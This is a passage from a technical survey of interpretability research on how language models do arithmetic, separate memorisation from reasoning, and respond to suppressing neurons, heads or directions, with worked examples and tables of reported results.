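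But the result doesn't rule out an algorithm in these models. Both teams chose neurons by their effect on the answer, in the layers where the answer emerges. An algorithm would also need neurons there to turn its result into a token, so suppressing them would stop the model from giving the answer however it had worked it out. Backup components may explain part of the accuracy that remains when only one heuristic is suppressed, although they can't make up for the loss of all 320 neurons.

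### Steering a sum towards a chosen digit

If a neuron represents "the result ends in 7", changing its activation should make the model give an answer ending in 7, not just any wrong answer. Du and colleagues tested this by trying to change one digit of the answer, for example to make the model give 137 for 120 + 16.

They first tried to sort the 320 neurons with the matching method of Nikankin and colleagues, but only 66 (21%) fitted a rule. This figure isn't comparable with the 91% because they looked only for rules about single digits of the result. They then trained a linear classifier on 8,000 sums to predict each digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons. It was over 90% accurate on 2,000 other sums. They used the size of a neuron's weight for a digit as the measure of its importance for that digit.

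To change a final 6 in the model's answer to a 7, for example, the researchers zeroed the 50 most important neurons for 6 and set the 50 most important for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. Averaged over all pairs of digits, this worked 81.4% of the time for the ones digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit, it worked only 39.0% of the time, even with 100 neurons for each digit, and almost never when the original hundreds digit was 0 or 1.

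Success also depended on which digit replaced which. Changing a final 3 into a 4 worked 90.1% of the time, but changing a 9 into a 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. Du and colleagues suggest that the model may represent digits on a circle, where 9 and 4 are on opposite sides. Independent rules for each digit would not obviously explain this pattern.

The method was less reliable in other models. Its average success for the ones digit was 49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B. In subtraction, Llama 3 8B reached 61.4% with 150 neurons.

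Du and colleagues also used steering to correct the model's mistakes, and fixed the ones digit in 213 of the 388 cases where it was wrong. Someone has to know the right digit in advance, so this isn't a way to make a model better at arithmetic. The result is strong evidence that the neurons control the digits of the answer, but steering would also work if the neurons only output an answer that had already been computed.

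### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A model can solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) wrote the same calculations as symbols, short word problems and Python code. The table shows how often three Llama models multiplied correctly.

| Model | Symbols | Word problems | Code |
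|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

These gaps could mean that each format has its own arithmetic neurons, or that the formats share neurons but activate them differently. To find out, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format and operation. They used a gradient estimate to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then patched each candidate to get the final ranking. They used 100 correctly solved prompts for the ranking and another 100 for testing.

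In Llama 3 8B, 784 neurons were important for addition in all three formats. If each format's top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers overlapped only by chance, the three formats would share less than one neuron in total on average. The overlap was proportionally greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most influential neurons are also the most general.

Causal tests also supported the role of the shared neurons in all three formats. Replacing their activations with averages quickly degraded the answers, while replacing equally many random neurons had little effect. When the researchers instead averaged all the other neurons in the later layers, the model still reached nearly its full score on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division required larger sets of neurons. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact in all of these tests.

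Next, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved when they were written as code or as word problems but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits.

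However, the copied activations may already contain the answer. The model has worked out the result by the later layers of the successful run, so copying enough neurons could pass it on without repairing any calculation. The researchers planned to check this by copying activations from a problem with different numbers. If the model then gave that problem's answer, the copying would be moving results between runs. They reported results only for the matched and random cases.

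It is also less clear that shared neurons follow the same rules in every format. On average, only 30.6% had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. This is far more than chance would produce, and the sets often overlap even when they differ. But the claim that nearly all shared neurons have a heuristic label in every format seems too strong, because for addition only 594 of the 784 neurons have a label, and the reported 96% must be a share of those.

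Two other studies support the idea of general arithmetic machinery. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits in five models by the connections between attention heads and MLPs rather than individual neurons. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar. When the model only had to spell out the expression, it used a different circuit, so the similarity comes from the calculation rather than the presence of numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of a Llama model and found that reasoning about cyclic concepts such as hours uses almost exclusively neurons from this set. With all the other neurons in that layer zeroed, the model was still 86% accurate, compared with 95% normally.

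Pruning a neuron because of its behaviour on bare sums is therefore likely to affect word problems, code and questions about time as well.

### Numbers on a helix

The main rival account describes a more orderly method. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number $a$ by its size and its position on several circles:

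$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^{\top}$$

Here $C$ is a matrix that places these nine values in the residual stream. A circle with $T = 10$ works like a clock with ten hours, on which 7, 17 and 27 share a position. To add 17 and 35, the model would add their angles. On the ten-hour clock, 17 is at 252° and 35 is at 180°. The total of 432° is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. The clock with $T = 100$ puts 17 at 61.2° and 35 at 126°, which add to 187.2°, the position of 52. In principle the large clock is enough to find the sum, but a small error on it could turn 52 into 53, and the smaller clocks can rule that out.

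Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing a number's representation with the helix fitted to it, which preserved most of the representation's effect on the answer. Removing the helix from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the number's whole representation. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

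The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the prompts when the rest were set to their average values. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to even results would then be a heuristic in one account and part of how the model uses the $T = 2$ circle in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

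The accounts mainly disagree about whether the model first forms a single representation of the sum. If it does, the drop in accuracy after suppression would mean that GPT-J had calculated the sum but could no longer output it, because zeroing neurons in layers 19 to 27 can't change anything in layer 18. The knockouts by Nikankin and colleagues in GPT-J start at layer 17, so they cover most of the output stage but only the end of the stage that builds the sum.

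The helix account also has an important gap, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one. A collection of heuristics could carry out that step. They also found that the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and suggest that the method may be one of several. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix preserved less of the effect than a generic summary of the same size, so it probably misses something there. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which also covers accounts in which models calculate digit by digit, concludes that there is still no unified understanding.

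### Longer answers and written steps

All the neuron knockouts above come from models that output the whole answer as one token. Many newer models write numbers one digit at a time, so no neuron can promote "158" directly. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied such a model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, with its thinking mode off. In a late layer, they found 22 directions in the residual stream that largely control the answer. Nine of them determine the next digit, while the other 13 also contain the number but have little effect on that digit.

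Those 13 directions seem to hold the rest of the answer until the model writes it. If the answer is 52 and the researchers replace the number in these directions with 57, the model should still write 5 but then continue with 7. For pairs like this, the first digit stayed the same and the second changed as predicted 77.6% of the time. The model has therefore computed more than the next digit before it starts writing. These experiments don't address whether heuristics or an algorithm produced that number.

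The circles matter less in this model, where the 11 directions that best fit them recovered 23% of the full effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. So results from older Llama models may be a poor guide to where newer models represent numbers and which neurons one would have to suppress.

Written reasoning could also affect the results, because it splits a calculation into small steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) examined how zeroing selected attention heads affects written solutions. In some examples the model followed an invalid or repetitive series of operations, mixed in quantities from the example in its prompt, or never reached its final answer. Zeroing random heads more often left the general structure of the solution intact. Suppressing neurons instead of attention heads might have a different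 effect.

With the 320 neurons that Du and colleagues found set to zero, Llama 3 8B can hardly add in one step. A direct test would be to have the altered model add 226 and 68 by writing out 6 + 8, then 2 + 6 plus the carried 1. If it succeeded, the neurons would be necessary only for adding in one step. If it failed on 6 + 8 as well, writing out the steps would not make up for their loss.

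## Testing whether reasoning survives suppression

When suppression reduces shortcut answers, the model may be using a sound method instead. But it may also have lost an ability it needs, or become biased toward different answers. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these outcomes, so researchers need several tests to rule out different explanations.

### Questions with and without the cue

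The most direct test compares a model's accuracy on questions with a helpful cue, a misleading cue and no cue. The table gives invented accuracies for a model before suppression and for three possible results after it.

| | Helpful cue | No cue | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| Shortcut removed | 66% | 65% | 64% |
| Model damaged | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| New preference against the cued answer | 40% | 65% | 90% |

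In the earlier example of cue mixes, a smaller accuracy gap between questions with helpful cues and those with misleading cues was a good sign. Here the gap shrinks to 2 points both when the shortcut is gone and when suppression has damaged the model. Accuracy on questions without a cue distinguishes the two cases. The shortcut never helped with those questions, so accuracy on them should stay the same if suppression removed only the shortcut.

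In the last row, the model avoids whatever answer the cue suggests. Its accuracy is still 65%, both without a cue and averaged over the three kinds of question, but the cue affects its answers as much as before, in the opposite direction. Anyone who tested only misleading cues would see accuracy rise from 40% to 90% and wrongly conclude that the suppression had worked well.

A new preference can also be unrelated to the cue, like the label preferences in multiple-choice tests. If a model starts to output "no" more often, its average accuracy may stay the same, so researchers should group questions by their correct answer and report accuracy for each group.

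### Fresh versions of known problems

A memorised solution has no visible cue to remove, so researchers change the problem. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Together they have 20 + 80 + 160 = 260 sheep. Rewording the problem leaves the answer at 260, while changing Seattle's count from 20 to 30 makes it 390.

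*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses such edits to distinguish reasoning from recall. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording changes. If the model is recalling the answer instead, it may still output 260 after the number has changed, and may fail when the wording is unfamiliar.

Tests on problems with changed numbers are more informative if they count the old answer separately from other wrong answers. If the old answer is 260 and the correct one is now 390, a model that switches from 260 to 390 under suppression has a working method. A model that switches to other wrong answers, such as 350 or 410, has stopped recalling the old answer but has no working method to replace it. Erasing neurons had roughly this second effect on multi-hop questions, where the old answer became less common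 but the correct one hardly became more common.

Changing the numbers in a problem can make it harder, so a fair test compares the same model's accuracy on the changed problems with and without suppression. Accuracy should stay the same or rise with suppression. A drop suggests that suppression damaged the model's reasoning, because the model had not memorised the answers to these problems.

### Checking the steps

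A correct final answer can follow from wrong steps, so researchers should also check the intermediate results, here 80 and 160. This matters even more when a model writes out its reasoning, because its final answer then mostly repeats what it has already written. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this in four models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, two of them trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With the reasoning in context, all four gave the final answer's tokens an average probability above 99.6%.

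A component can seem unimportant for the answer even though the reasoning depends on it. Mishra compared two ways of pruning the same number of attention heads in the two smaller models. Keeping the heads that mattered most for the reasoning text led to accuracies 27.6 and 32.2 points higher than keeping those that mattered most for the final answer. The effect of suppression is therefore best measured where a result first appears. A researcher can check whether the model uses its written steps at all by altering one. For example, changing 160 to 170 should change the total to 270 if the model uses that step.

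Accuracy can also drop because a model fails to present a readable answer, so formatting needs a separate check. With the better choice of heads, over 97% of outputs still had a readable final answer even when accuracy had roughly halved, so the models had become less able to solve the problems. With the worse choice, only 56% to 64% of outputs had one, so part of the lost accuracy may come from failing to present an answer.

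### Other abilities and different strengths

Tests of unrelated abilities, such as translation or general knowledge, can reveal broad damage. But a neuron may also contribute to tasks similar to the original one, as the arithmetic neurons do to word problems and code, so the tests should include those tasks too.

Perplexity is a popular quick check, but Mishra argues that it can miss damage to reasoning. The evidence is mixed. In the ordinary 7B model, the worse choice of heads lowered accuracy by 20.5 points even though the model predicted the reasoning text better. With only three runs, however, the true effect could be anything from a 7-point gain to a 38-point loss. In the smaller R1-trained model, perplexity gave a clear warning, increasing about 24-fold with the worse choice.

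Testing only one strength of suppression can also mislead. As Mishra pruned more heads, accuracy at first stayed close to its original level and then fell steeply. The smaller R1-trained model started at 62.7% accuracy and had lost half of that by the time 40 of its 336 heads were pruned. A single test could make pruning look harmless if run just before the steep fall, or make the last few heads pruned look essential if run just after it.

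Good evidence that the neurons are specific to a shortcut would be a range of suppression strengths over which the cue's effect shrinks while accuracy without the cue holds. If the cue's effect and this accuracy fall together at every strength, the neurons probably serve the sound method as well. The random-neuron control should cover the same range of strengths.

The number of neurons also affects how consistent the measurements are. Mishra ranked MLP neurons by their effect on the reasoning text, once on each half of the data. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06 for single neurons, but 0.78 for groups of 100. Removing a group usually made the model's predictions worse, even though the effects of removing its neurons one at a time added up to an improvement. Mishra concludes that the neurons cancel each other's effects. But the single-neuron effects were smaller than the rounding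 error, so their sums may be mostly error. Either way, researchers should test the whole set they plan to suppress rather than add up results for single neurons.

### Recall and reasoning in 60 prompts

Suppression can pass all these tests only if the shortcut and the sound method depend on different enough parts of the model. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report the clearest separation in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that respond differently to recall and reasoning tasks, then disabled each group.

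| Disabled components | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

A separation in both directions is much stronger evidence than a drop in recall alone, which might only mean that recall is more fragile. The experiment is too small and the paper too inconsistent to establish such a separation.

The dataset has only 30 recall and 30 reasoning prompts, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so changes of 2% and 3% can't come from a single run through 30 questions, and the paper doesn't explain how they arose. Its abstract claims a consistent pattern across Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral to future work.

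It is also unclear which layers support which ability. According to the text, early layers support recall and layers 17 to 27 support reasoning. But the table of consistently specialised layers lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and lists layers 17, 19 and 25 for recall.

Some of the reasoning questions don't require reasoning. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model can answer from memory. The dataset also includes better questions, in which the model has to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. But these look so different from "What is the capital of France?" that the selected components might respond to the format instead of the need to reason.

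Mishra tried and failed to find components that matter specifically for reasoning rather than in general. The scores for reasoning alone were no stronger than noise. Protecting the highest-scoring components during pruning also worked worse than protecting the generally important ones, no matter how many Mishra protected.

### Wrong answers that depend on right ones

To study memorisation in a more controlled setting, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong. One model learned to add four-digit numbers, and another learned two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The wrong answers were random, so a model could learn them only by memorising them. By the end of training, both models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still answered new questions correctly.

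The models still computed the right answers to questions for which they had memorised wrong ones. The researchers read off the addition model's prediction for the first digit after each layer. After the second-to-last layer, the model predicted the correct digit for about 50% of these sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, it predicted the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%.

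In the two-hop model, the researchers removed information about the bridge entity, here the mentor, from the residual stream. This made correct answers to new questions much less likely, but it also weakened the memorised answers. The model's memory of wrong answers therefore partly depended on the reasoning step involving the mentor, although it could have stored them without that step.

One neuron in the addition model shows why such memories are hard to prune. The neuron is normally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the model memorised this wrong answer, the neuron's activation on the problem was 2.07, and afterwards it was 0.18. The model had memorised the error partly by weakening a useful heuristic on this one problem. Pruning the neuron would hardly affect the memorised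 answer, since its activation there is already near zero, but it would remove the heuristic from every other sum that depends on it.

Patching worked much better. When Du and colleagues restored the MLP activations from an earlier checkpoint, the model's memory of the wrong answers became much weaker and its accuracy on new sums was 100%. Memory and reasoning can therefore be separated even when they share neurons, if researchers know what each neuron's activation should be on each input. The earlier checkpoint provided that information because it could already add almost perfectly, but a base model could not do so for a skill learned only in later training.

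### Giving memories their own neurons

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) studied memorised prose instead of wrong answers. They trained a model on 20,000 short stories and another 100 repeated 128 times each. Pruning the neurons behind the repeated stories also made the model worse at predicting new ones. In a second experiment, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. Pruning then did less harm, especially when they chose the neurons with integrated gradients. A random string has little in common with ordinary prose, so the model can store it while relying less on what it uses to write stories.

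Ghosal and colleagues next tried to force a separation during training. They let repeated stories change only the weights of designated memory neurons, and all other stories change only the remaining neurons. The model learned less about writing in general, because most of its neurons never learned from the repeated stories. Removing the memory neurons still worsened predictions on new stories, and the harm grew as training went on.

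This happens because the memory neurons stay active while the other neurons learn. Suppose the right output for part of an ordinary story is 5, and the memory neurons contribute 2. Training then teaches the other neurons to supply the remaining 3. Without the memory neurons, the output is 3 instead of 5. The researchers call this co-adaptation and prove that it happens in a simplified two-layer network.

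Their own remedy is to give each story a specific combination of "memorization sinks". In the main experiment, 70% of the MLP neurons are always active and the other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each story's identifier switches on about 30% of the pool, and these are the same sinks every time the story recurs. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

This works because general patterns recur in many stories, while the exact wording of one story does not. Training on other stories tends to overwrite that wording in the shared neurons before the story appears again. The sinks retain it for longer because they are off most of the time. Because the active sinks keep changing, the shared neurons can't come to depend on any particular group of them.

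With the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories, which is close to zero in an ordinary model, rose to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In tests on larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new text. Much of the memorisation therefore remained outside the sinks.

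The method has to be part of training, so it can't repair an existing model. It also requires someone to recognise repeated texts. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, so it is unclear whether multi-step reasoning would survive just as well.

### The rule and the noise in one neuron

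In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested whether pruning can separate a rule from memorised errors. They trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 113, where each answer is the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible problems, and up to 80% of its answers were wrong. The test problems had correct answers.

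To rank the neurons, they calculate a strength for each neuron $m$:

$$\text{Str}_m = \max_k |w_{mk}| \times \phi\big(\max_i |u_{mi}| + \max_j |v_{mj}|\big)$$

Here $u_m$ and $v_m$ are the neuron's weights for the first and second number, $w_m$ contains its output weights, and $\phi$ is the activation function, usually ReLU. If the largest weights in $u_m$, $v_m$ and $w_m$ are 2, 1.5 and 3, the strength is $3 \times (2 + 1.5) = 10.5$. This is roughly the largest effect the neuron could have on any answer.

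For the "generalisation" part, Liu and Lu kept the strongest neurons, using accuracy on a separate set of correct problems to choose how many. For the "memorisation" part, they started with the weakest neurons and added more until these could reproduce a fixed share of the wrong training answers. In wide networks, the two parts had no neurons in common.

This looks like a clean separation, but the parts come from opposite ends of one ranking, so they can't overlap unless together they exceed the whole network. That the weak neurons can reproduce errors doesn't show that the strong ones contain none. Accuracy suggests that they do. On new problems, the strong neurons alone did better than the full network, especially when few training answers were wrong, but the improvement was limited. (The researchers plot the accuracies of the parts without giving figures.)

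Splitting each neuron worked much better than deleting whole neurons. In a network that has learned modular addition, a neuron's weights rise and fall like a wave as the input number goes from 0 to 112. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, this gave nearly perfect accuracy on new problems, while the discarded parts of the weights retained most of the memorised errors. The network had learned the rule, but the rule and the errors shared neurons, so deleting whole neurons couldn't separate them.

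They also tried this on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final matrix. The model then reproduced 36.8% of the wrong training answers, down from 100%, while its accuracy on new problems rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. It still gave 98.1% of the correct training answers.

These are small models trained on a task with a known mathematical solution. The method works because the researchers know that the rule consists of waves, so they know what to keep in the neurons. Nobody knows what to keep in the neurons that a large model uses for word problems. The result is good evidence that pruning can fail even when a model has learned the rule, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large language models.

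### Removing memorised text and losing arithmetic

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of abilities in OLMo-2 7B. They removed directions from the model's MLP weight matrices. This differs from neuron pruning because a direction can involve every neuron in a layer, but it addresses the same question.

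Curvature describes how sharply the model's loss changes as its weights move away from their trained values. The loss on each memorised passage curves sharply in a different direction. Suppose each of 100 passages has a curvature of 10 in its own direction and 1 in a direction they all share. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 0.1 in each passage's own direction and 1 in the shared direction. Directions with low average curvature are therefore likely to matter for only a few passages.

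Merullo and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of components and estimate the curvature of each:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Component $(i,j)$ reads the input along $v_j$ and writes along $u_i$, with strength $C_{ij}$. The average squared input along $v_j$ is $\mu_j$, and the average squared gradient along $u_i$ is $\lambda_i$, both measured over about 20 million tokens of training text. The researchers keep the components with the highest $\Pi_{ij}$ until these account for at least 60% of the total, and delete the rest. If four components had shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, they would keep the first two. They did this to the gate and up matrices in layers 23 to 25.

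The table compares this edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns, from examples of text to forget and text to keep, which individual MLP weights to switch off. The first two rows show how many memorised passages the model continued word for word, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
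| Memorised historical quotes | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Trivia without a source text | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
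| Ordering seven objects from clues | 32.8% | 30.4% | 36.0% |

After the curvature edit, the model's accuracy was 95% to 106% of its original level on the main logical reasoning tests, but only 66% to 74% on mathematics. It was 93% to 99% of the original level when the facts were in the prompt, compared with 74% to 86% when the model had to recall them. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, with a 78% relative drop in naming companies' chief executives, and hardly changed on some common facts, such as countries' largest cities. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general harm.

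The sheep problem shows that the edit can damage a calculation without damaging the plan behind it. The edited model correctly worked out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse and wrote down the right final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. This is only one example, and Merullo and colleagues note that other outputs changed more.

The example of improved Boolean reasoning is less convincing. The model has to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "True" and the edited one answered "False". But the edited model reached the right answer by wrongly stating that "False or not (True)" is true and ignoring the rule that "and" comes before "or". The average gain of 4.8 points on this task, which would be 12 questions out of 250, could also come partly from a new preference for one of the two answers.

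Some of the logic tasks couldn't have revealed any damage, because the original model did about as well on them as it would have by guessing. It scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% when tracking three, five and seven shuffled objects. The tasks about liars and ordering objects are better evidence that logical reasoning survived, because the model started well above chance on them.

Arithmetic may have suffered so much because the model had memorised many calculations, or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that ordinary text seldom uses. Both would have low average curvature, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. Recomputing the curvature on text with far more arithmetic would help to distinguish them. If an edit based on the new curvature preserved the model's ability to calculate with new numbers, the original edit had probably removed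 a general mechanism because the text rarely used it.

The results for BalancedSubnet show that a model can stop reciting selected texts without losing so much of its arithmetic ability, but it's doubtful that the method removed the memories. The method left most of the quotes intact, and the model often just repeated the word "measure" when given the opening of a memorised passage. It may still have recognised the passages and learned to respond with nonsense.

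### What counts as memory

The studies disagree partly because they define memory differently. Du and colleagues, like Liu and Lu, study memorized wrong answers to problems that follow a rule, so the memory has to override the rule's answer. A leaked test answer is usually correct and has nothing to override, so the model could recall it without doing the calculation. Ghosal and colleagues define memory as unusually good prediction of repeated stories, but much of what makes those stories predictable also applies to new ones. Fartale and colleagues count knowing a capital city as memory, although a two-hop question may require that fact.

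The choice of task also matters. A logic puzzle or a question with a source text provides most of the information the model needs, so reasoning can survive a loss of stored knowledge. GSM8K also requires accurate arithmetic, and a multi-hop question without a source text requires stored facts. If suppression removes the arithmetic ability or the facts, the model will fail even if it can still work out which steps to take.

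Models also differ in when they learn the rule. The addition model of Du and colleagues learned to add before it memorised the errors, so an earlier checkpoint had the skill without the memories. The networks of Liu and Lu memorised their training answers early and became good at new problems only much later. In the story model of Ghosal and colleagues, predictions of repeated and new stories improved at the same time. Neither Liu and Lu's networks nor the story model has an obvious earlier checkpoint with the ability but not the memories.

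## Suppressing attention heads, directions or features instead

Suppressing whole neurons can damage a sound method along with the shortcut, because one neuron can serve several functions and one function can be spread over many neurons. In *NeuronTune*, a study of classifiers that rely on misleading cues, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) expect each unit in a classifier's final representation to mix the cue with features that define the class.

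Suppose that a model judges film reviews with two neurons. Let $s$ be 1 if the reviewer praises the film and −1 if the reviewer criticises it. Let $c$ be 1 if a certain actor's name appears and 0 if it doesn't. The activations are

$$a_1 = 2c + s, \qquad a_2 = -c + 2s$$

and the model answers "positive" when $a_1$ is above zero, so the name counts for twice as much as the opinion.

| Review | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1$ with neuron 1 zeroed | $a_1$ with the cue's direction removed |
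|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, no actor | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Criticism, no actor | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Praise, actor | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Criticism, actor | 1 (wrong) | −3 | 0 | −1 |

Zeroing neuron 1 removes the shortcut but also leaves the model unable to classify any review. The actor's name adds 2 to neuron 1's activation and subtracts 1 from neuron 2's, so its effect lies along the direction (2, −1). Removing only that direction makes all four answers correct.

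To find the direction, one can subtract the average activations for reviews without the actor from the average for reviews with the actor. This gives (2, −1) if praise is equally common in both groups. If 90% of the reviews with the actor are favourable and the others are evenly split, the difference is (2.8, 0.6), which also reflects some of the difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews. Working with directions therefore still requires data in which the cue doesn't predict the right answer.

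### Heads that carry an actor's name to the answer

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut of this kind in GPT-2 by training it to classify 24,862 film reviews, after inserting an actor's name into about 0.3% of them. One actor, called "Good", appeared only in positive reviews, and another, called "Bad", only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, once with the original name, once with the Good actor's name and once with the Bad actor's. The Bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the Good actor's name lowered it on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

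To find the components responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that controls which later components receive the replaced activation. They took 200 positive reviews with the Bad actor and ran each again with the actor's name replaced by a neutral one of the same length and gender. Then they copied one component's activation at a time from the second run into the first, letting it affect the output directly but not through later components. A few late attention heads mattered most, especially one in layer 11, while no MLP layer had much direct effect.

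When they patched components only through their influence on these heads, the MLP layers did matter, particularly the first. MLP neurons at the name's position seem to retrieve information about the actor, which the heads then carry to the last token, where it shifts the prediction towards one label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so if the review goes on "but I dozed off", those words can't affect the information that the heads take from the name. A neuron search limited to the last token, like the comparative score for leaked questions, would miss the neurons at the name.

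This path accounts for more than half of the shortcut's effect. Copying its activations from a run with the Bad actor into a run with a random name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, while the actor's name itself lowered it by 19.5 points.

The table shows accuracy before and after Eshuijs and colleagues disabled the heads.

| Reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
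| Positive | 97.7% → 89.4% | 82.5% → 82.2% | 62.9% → 81.4% |
| Negative | 31.6% → 61.8% | 72.5% → 73.1% | 88.7% → 74.8% |

As one would hope, accuracy fell where the name had helped, rose where it had misled, and hardly changed without the cue. The average loss from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6. Most of the remaining loss comes from the Good actor in negative reviews, perhaps because the path patching used only the Bad actor and so missed other heads.

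The team also used the mechanism to find cues that nobody had planted. For each token, they multiplied each important head's attention to the token by the push towards a label that the head would copy from it, then added up the results. If a head gives a name 0.6 of its attention and would copy a push of 5, it adds 3 to the name's score. In reviews without planted names, this score picked out ratings such as "4/10", a known shortcut in this dataset.

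A name is an easy case because it appears at one position, and a head has to move the information from there to the answer. A cue without a fixed position, such as a familiar style of question, may depend on more heads. GPT-2 is also an old, small model, and Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a much broader claim. They argue that one direction in the residual stream governs whether a model reasons or recalls. To compute it, they take the residual stream $h(x)$ at the last token of each question in a given layer, and subtract the average over memory questions $D_M$ from the average over reasoning questions $D_R$:

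$$r = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{x \in D_R} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x \in D_M} h(x)$$

They can then remove the direction, as in the film example, or push the model along it by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha r$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall.

The reasoning questions include GSM8K, and the memory questions include PopQA, a set of factual questions. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needs, and the researchers split the set at a rating of 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with these ratings. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the middle.

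The table shows accuracy before and after steering, with $\alpha$ tuned on separate questions.

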